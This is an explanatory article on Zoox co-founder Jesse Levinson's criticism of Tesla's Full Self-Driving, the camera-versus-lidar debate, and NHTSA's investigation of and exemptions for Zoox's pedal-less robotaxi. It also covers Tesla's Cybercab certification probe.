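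### Levinson's dispute with Tesla

Levinson's best-known criticism of a competitor was about software. Tesla sells its customers a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), and in October 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a version that would need no supervision in California and Texas the following year. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference on October 30, the interviewer asked Levinson whether regulation or technology was Tesla's bigger problem, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's FSD bashed by Zoox executive ahead of robotaxi rollout*. He said Tesla didn't "have technology that works." (Some pages date the remark to 2025, probably because TechCrunch's *The future of AI on wheels, according to Jesse Levinson from Zoox* (2025) re-released the interview as a podcast that January.)

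Levinson used "works" to describe a system "so reliable and robust that you don't need a person in it," as opposed to driver assistance. He owned a Tesla and sometimes used FSD, but found it stressful because it usually did the right thing, which made him complacent, and then did something wrong.

The gap between the two kinds of system was very large at the time. Electrek's *Elon Musk snaps at Zoox co-founder over critical Tesla FSD comments* (2024) put FSD at about 150 miles between critical interventions. If only one in 100 of those interventions prevented an injury crash, FSD without a driver would have had an injury crash every 15,000 miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's cities is about one every 260,000 miles. A driver who went a week without intervening could easily think the system was nearly finished. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reported that Waymo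 makes a similar point when it calls developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit."

Musk replied that without Amazon's bailout, Levinson's "company would be dead already." The reply was irrelevant to whether FSD worked, but it has some truth, since PYMNTS reports that Zoox was struggling by 2020 and needed more capital than it could easily raise as a private company.

Landymore (2024), in *Shots Fired*, reported that Levinson dismissed the idea of a driverless Tesla service in 2025. Levinson was right about that year, since Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin that summer but with safety monitors in the cars. The Austin fleet did not appear to be running entirely without monitors until August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

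Since then, Tesla has expanded quickly. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that its total mileage without monitors rose from 380,000 in late July to more than 1 million by September 3. In the week ending October 18, its cars drove 438,000 such miles in Austin. Musk said the race with Waymo there "was never a real contest," but Lambert points out that he was comparing Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for the spring. Across all cities, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average and about ten times what Zoox had been averaging.

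Levinson's 2024 description is out of date in one important respect, because Tesla now operates cars with nobody in them to take over. It is less clear whether the system is reliable enough to meet the rest of his definition. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* counted 14 crashes by January 2026 and put the rate at nearly four times that of human drivers. That count predates most of the driverless miles and includes at least one crash at 4 mph. Human drivers often don't report such minor collisions, which makes Tesla look worse by comparison.

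Musk and Levinson have moved closer on vehicle design. Tesla's new robotaxi, the Cybercab, began driving on public roads in September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. Rogelberg reports that Levinson distinguished Zoox even from the Cybercab by saying Zoox never designed its vehicle for a driver. The distinction is weak because the Cybercab, like Zoox's vehicle, has no steering wheel or pedals.

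### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The remaining disagreement is about which sensors the car should use. A camera records color and detail, so software can use its images to read signs and traffic lights, but has to infer how far away things are. Lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses, which take about a millionth of a second to return from an object 150 meters away. Radar does the same with radio waves, and can also measure how fast an object is approaching.

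Tesla's cars drive with cameras and a neural network trained on huge amounts of driving footage. Levinson said at TechCrunch Disrupt that no such system could drive as safely as a human, and that the technology was "not close to existing." He thought Tesla needed much more hardware.

In June 2025, Levinson described Zoox's alternative as a "hybrid architecture," according to a quotation on CEOInterviews' *Jesse Levinson on AI architecture*. Zoox uses neural networks throughout, but its vehicles also measure the 3D structure of their surroundings directly, and their software has explicit instructions to avoid hitting things. If a mattress falls off a truck and the neural network doesn't recognize it, lidar can still detect a solid object in the lane, and the vehicle can brake without knowing what it is.

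This protection has drawbacks. Levinson told the HumanX audience that a robotaxi may be tracking 300 things, any of which might hit it, so it can easily overreact and brake. The motorcycle crashes that led to Zoox's first recall show that unnecessary braking can hurt people too. More sensors also don't guarantee that the software will interpret a scene correctly, as shown by the robotaxi that drove into a smoky fire scene.

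The best argument for Tesla's approach is scale. Its customers' cars supply driving footage from far more places than a robotaxi fleet can visit, and the company says this prepares its software for unusual situations. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, said on a 2024 podcast, according to Business Insider, that Tesla uses lidar only to gather data and train its software. If the software can learn from those measurements to judge distance using cameras, he argued, millions of cars can benefit without each needing its own lidar. Karpathy thought this could put Tesla ahead within a decade.

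Levinson's business makes extra sensors easier to afford. In an invented example, equipment that costs $20,000 adds 5 cents a mile to a robotaxi that lasts 400,000 miles, but 40 cents a mile to a private car that drives 50,000 miles before the equipment is obsolete. Each company's choice therefore suits the product it originally set out to sell.

Tesla's older cars lend some support to Levinson's hardware criticism. *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI, relays a December 2026 Electrek report that Musk blamed a hardware bug for limiting the memory speed of an older Tesla computer, which is used in about 4 million cars. But a bug in the computer doesn't show that cameras are inadequate.

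Waymo's results support Levinson's position on sensors more than his position on vehicles, because its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. The results show that this combination can work well, but they don't rule out cameras alone working well too. Tesla's crash record will be better evidence on cameras alone. At 558,000 miles a week, human drivers would have about two injury crashes a week by Waymo's benchmark, so a few months of complete data should show whether Tesla's cars do better.

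## Federal rules for vehicles without steering wheels or pedals

Leaving out the driver's controls put Zoox in conflict with federal rules written for cars with drivers. Waymo avoided the conflict by using adapted cars. In January 2025 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said Waymo's next vehicle would keep its human controls because the law required them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors* (2025).

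Zoox declared its robotaxi legal in June 2022 and won permission to charge for rides four years later. Levinson has said little publicly about the dispute during those years, so most of Zoox's side of it comes from the company's letters to NHTSA.

### How the standards and exemptions work

Every new vehicle sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Each standard covers one subject, such as mirrors, window glass or brakes. NHTSA writes the standards but, unlike European regulators, doesn't approve new models before they go on sale. Under self-certification, the manufacturer determines that its vehicle complies and attaches a label saying so.

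In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) summarized what self-certification involves. A manufacturer must take "reasonable care" to make sure the vehicle complies. It can rely on simulation or engineering analysis as well as physical tests, and it doesn't have to send NHTSA any of the evidence. NHTSA can investigate afterward, and a violation can lead to a recall.

The brake standard, FMVSS 135, sets requirements for both performance and equipment. In one performance test, a car traveling at 62 mph has to stop within about 230 feet. The standard also requires that the driver be able to apply the main brakes with a foot control. A driverless vehicle that could stop in 150 feet would easily meet the performance requirement, but it would violate the equipment requirement if it had no pedal.

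The lack of a steering wheel does not violate federal safety standards. NHTSA changed them in 2022 to allow vehicles without one, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

A company whose vehicle doesn't comply with federal safety standards can ask NHTSA for an exemption. One kind covers research and demonstrations, and another, under a regulation called Part 555, lets a company sell up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles a year or put them into commercial service. According to NHTSA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), a Part 555 exemption must serve the public interest and meet one of four legal tests. Zoox chose the test for overall safety, which required it to show that complying with the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe as one that meets them all.

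The petition route looked unpromising when Zoox was finishing its vehicle. General Motors and Ford had petitioned to deploy vehicles without steering wheels and brake pedals, but the petitions "lingered for years" before the companies withdrew them, according to Carrier Management (2025).

### Zoox's reading and NHTSA's reading

On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that its robotaxi met every applicable standard. That September, NHTSA ordered the company to explain the certification, and Zoox's general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, answered in November with the 2022 letter.

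Nalevanko argued that the standards are about performance. The law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for "motor vehicle or motor vehicle equipment performance," so Zoox looked at the safety purpose of each requirement that seemed to call for manual controls. On this reading, a brake pedal exists so that the driver can stop the car, and a vehicle whose computer driver can stop it without a pedal meets the rule's purpose.

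In its testing, Zoox assessed 20 standards with NHTSA's published procedures, four with minor adjustments to those procedures, and three with its own methods of applying the controls. The public version of the letter doesn't list those three, but the brake standard is probably one of them.

The letter cites two precedents. In 1999, NHTSA allowed a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted automatically, although a literal reading of the transmission standard would have prohibited it. The agency interpreted the standard according to its purpose and planned to update the text. In 2016, it decided that a rule requiring the driver's brake "to be depressed" could cover a brake that the vehicle applied itself.

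NHTSA read the standards more literally. According to Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), NHTSA's position was that a vehicle needs certain hand and foot controls, mirrors and windshield wipers even if no human will ever drive it. When it opened its investigation on March 3, 2023, NHTSA (2023) wrote that it would examine how far Zoox had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures" or on its own judgment that some standards didn't apply.

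Zoox's interpretation makes sense as policy, but it was a risky reading of the law. The 2016 precedent concerned how a brake could operate, and letting a company leave out the pedal is a bigger step. In both precedents NHTSA had interpreted the rule, while Zoox reached its own conclusion and attached the label. Zoox had a fair complaint about consistency, though. In its 2025 letter, it pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted vehicles without a driver's seat or some of the manual controls, which made it harder to know which controls were still mandatory.

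The argument from purpose also doesn't cover everything NHTSA found. Federal inspectors found that the robotaxi's windshields weren't made of the required type of glass, which Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called "a big screwup." A computer that drives using cameras and lidar doesn't need mirrors, but the right window glass protects passengers whoever is driving.

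### From investigation to demonstration exemption

The investigation was still open in October 2024, when Levinson announced at TechCrunch Disrupt that Zoox would start rolling out its purpose-built vehicles in San Francisco and Las Vegas within weeks. *Is Amazon's robotaxi company trying to sidestep federal safety laws?* (Hawkins, 2024) noted that the event included little discussion of the investigation. Brooks told Hawkins that deploying the vehicles would violate federal law and that Zoox was "putting a foot over the red line."

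NHTSA sent Zoox its inspection report that December. Three agency employees had gone to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape, and had documented apparent violations of eight standards. The findings became public in March 2025, after The Washington Post obtained the report from state regulators. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later." Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, said the findings didn't necessarily mean the vehicle was unsafe and didn't address how well it drove.

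California requires autonomous vehicles to comply with the federal standards, so Wansley also didn't see how the state could let Zoox keep testing under its state permits without a federal exemption. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said only that it was aware of the review.

Zoox asked for a demonstration exemption on June 5, 2025. It maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS," but said it was applying to resolve the matter. It also said it expected to keep its robotaxis on public roads while NHTSA decided.

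NHTSA granted the exemption on August 4 and the same day closed the investigation, which by then covered 64 vehicles. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying such vehicles itself, and required the company to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all the standards. The exemption did not cover some 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads.

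Koopman's description fits the outcome fairly well. Zoox operated for more than two years under a certification that its regulator doubted, and never conceded that it was wrong. In Zoox's defense, it could not have used the quicker demonstration exemption in 2022, because NHTSA reserved those exemptions for imported vehicles until April 2025. But it could have filed a Part 555 petition, as General Motors and Ford had, and waited for a decision.

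The exemption came with 28 conditions. Among other things, NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from charging fares, required a trained remote assistant to be on duty, and confined the vehicles to named areas with speed limits of 25 to 45 mph. Zoox had to report any crash within one business day. It also had to report each vehicle's mileage every month, with details of every acceleration or braking event above 0.5 g, which is enough to stop a vehicle from 30 mph in less than three seconds. The monthly reports therefore include hard braking that doesn't end in a crash, which Zoox's own collision metric seems to leave out.

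Another condition prohibited driving in heavy smoke. The robotaxi that drove into a smoky fire scene in June 2026 shows how hard that is to guarantee, since software can't avoid smoke that it fails to detect. (The letter made allowances for conditions that a vehicle encountered unexpectedly, so this may not have been a breach.)

### The commercial exemption

Zoox petitioned for a Part 555 exemption on August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after receiving its first exemption. NHTSA took comments from March 11 to April 10, 2026, and announced its approval on July 30. Zoox is now exempt from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, mirrors, brakes, window glass and two aspects of protecting passengers in a crash.

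| | Demonstration exemption | Commercial exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Length | One year | Two years |
| Vehicles | Only those listed, with no more than 50 in use at first | Up to 2,500 a year |
| Fares | Prohibited | Allowed, with state and local approval |
| Operating limits | Set out in the letter | Set in authorizations that NHTSA can update |

A separate rule change let NHTSA extend commercial exemptions to vehicles that a company had already built. Without it, Zoox might have needed new vehicles before it could charge for rides.

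Supporters point out that a robotaxi doesn't need equipment for human drivers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the petition and has long argued for performance-based rules and for exemptions from outdated ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* added that requiring human controls could interfere with the automated driving system (ADS). That concern is reasonable, because a passenger could accidentally step on a working brake pedal and stop the vehicle in traffic.

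Labor unions objected in a comment by the Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). After the grant, Cathy Chase, the president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment, and that there was no evidence yet that autonomous vehicles were safe. She overstated the point, because Waymo's crash record is such evidence. But there is little public evidence that Zoox's vehicles are safe, and NHTSA's decision didn't add much to it.

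### What NHTSA judged and what it left to Zoox

NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's argument about overall safety in its notice of the grant. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle," Carrier Management (2026) reported. He was comparing hardware performance, such as how quickly the robotaxi can stop relative to a car with a brake pedal.

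NHTSA didn't hold the software to any similar standard. In its decision, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that there are no performance requirements for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver, and that in deciding on an exemption it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance."

Suppose two robotaxis have identical brakes, but one takes a second longer to detect a pedestrian. At 30 mph, that robotaxi travels another 44 feet before it starts to brake. Both would do equally well on the brake standard, although one is much more dangerous.

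The law also directs scrutiny to the wrong place. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle lacks certain equipment, not because it drives without a human. A company could use much worse software to drive an ordinary car without a human and wouldn't need a federal exemption.

The exemption gives NHTSA more control over Zoox than it has over a company with adapted cars. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, keep its remote operators in the United States and publish maps of where it operates. Morrison said NHTSA could "pull the exemption" if it saw major safety problems. However, regulators didn't require Zoox to prove beforehand that its robotaxis drive better than people.

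The grant supports Zoox's claim that its vehicle is as safe as an ordinary one in the areas the eight standards cover. Levinson's claim that the vehicle drives more safely than a human still depends on the company's safety case.

### Levinson's own statements on regulation

Levinson has rarely discussed what the government should require of robotaxis. Speaking about the environment in the 2021 GeekWire interview, he said government should constrain markets where they harm other people. The same principle could justify strict rules for robotaxis, which can injure people who never chose to ride in one, but his comment is not enough to show that he endorsed such rules.

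At TechCrunch Disrupt in October 2024, Levinson treated regulation as a smaller obstacle for Tesla than its technology. His own company, Zoox, was under federal investigation at the time, so regulation was a serious obstacle for it. In December 2025 he forecast paid rides, subject to regulators' approval, but the forecast doesn't show whether he thought their requirements were sensible.

No detailed public statement by Levinson has turned up on the legal case for self-certification, the terms of the exemptions or whether national rules should replace state permits. Zoox's position on the first two comes from its letters and petition. On state permits, the company said after the July grant that it was working with Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

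No federal rule requires companies to meet the condition for release that Levinson set out in 2021, so companies that disagree with him can set a lower standard.

### The new rules and the Cybercab

NHTSA is rewriting its standards so that vehicles like Zoox's won't need special permission. Its July 2026 announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, listed proposed changes to the standards on brakes, wipers and defrosting, among others. The agency also planned changes to the rules on mirrors, lighting and some interior equipment. Once it finishes, the agency wrote, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary."

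That may be too optimistic in Zoox's case. The list includes seven of the eight standards from which Zoox is exempt, but omits FMVSS 205, which covers window glass. Zoox may have to change its glass or keep asking for an exemption.

NHTSA is working with a consortium run by an SAE affiliate on a test of how well automated vehicles drive, which removing the pedal requirement won't provide. The project has $5 million and three years to gather data and help develop the first performance standards for these vehicles. Morrison expects federal standards by the end of the Trump administration, in January 2029, but three years from the announcement is July 2029. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, so the company will probably need a renewal or the revised equipment rules before any driving standard exists.

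Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs on September 3, 2026, without waiting for the new rules. It had certified that the cars met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the case covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how much Tesla relied on its own judgment that certain standards don't apply. DaSilva (2026) reported in *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* that Tesla considers the car exempt from the rules on manual controls.

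This is close to what Zoox did in 2022, but Tesla has less excuse. Zoox could plausibly say that the rules were ambiguous and that an exemption was unlikely to come soon. By September 2026, NHTSA had rejected Zoox's reading of the rules and granted the company two exemptions. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, as saying the investigation probably showed that NHTSA was "super frustrated with Tesla."

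Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, thought the Zoox decision would help Tesla. He told Axios that NHTSA had removed the performance of Tesla's software as an obstacle to self-certification by putting its own limited role on record. He may be right about the software, but the Cybercab has no brake pedal, and NHTSA has said the existing standards remain in force until it finishes revising them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The proposed revisions also weaken Tesla's case, since NHTSA would have little reason to rewrite the brake standard if the standard already allowed cars without pedals.

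NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions. Tesla answered them, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported in November that the public version of Tesla's response contains no information. Zoox also withheld most of the technical details from its public answer in 2022, but it published its legal argument.

Only Congress can raise the limit of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in stages to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on it, and the limit was still 2,500 when NHTSA approved Zoox's petition. Zoox hopes to build 10,000 robotaxis a year, which would require either a new law or revised standards that its vehicle can meet.
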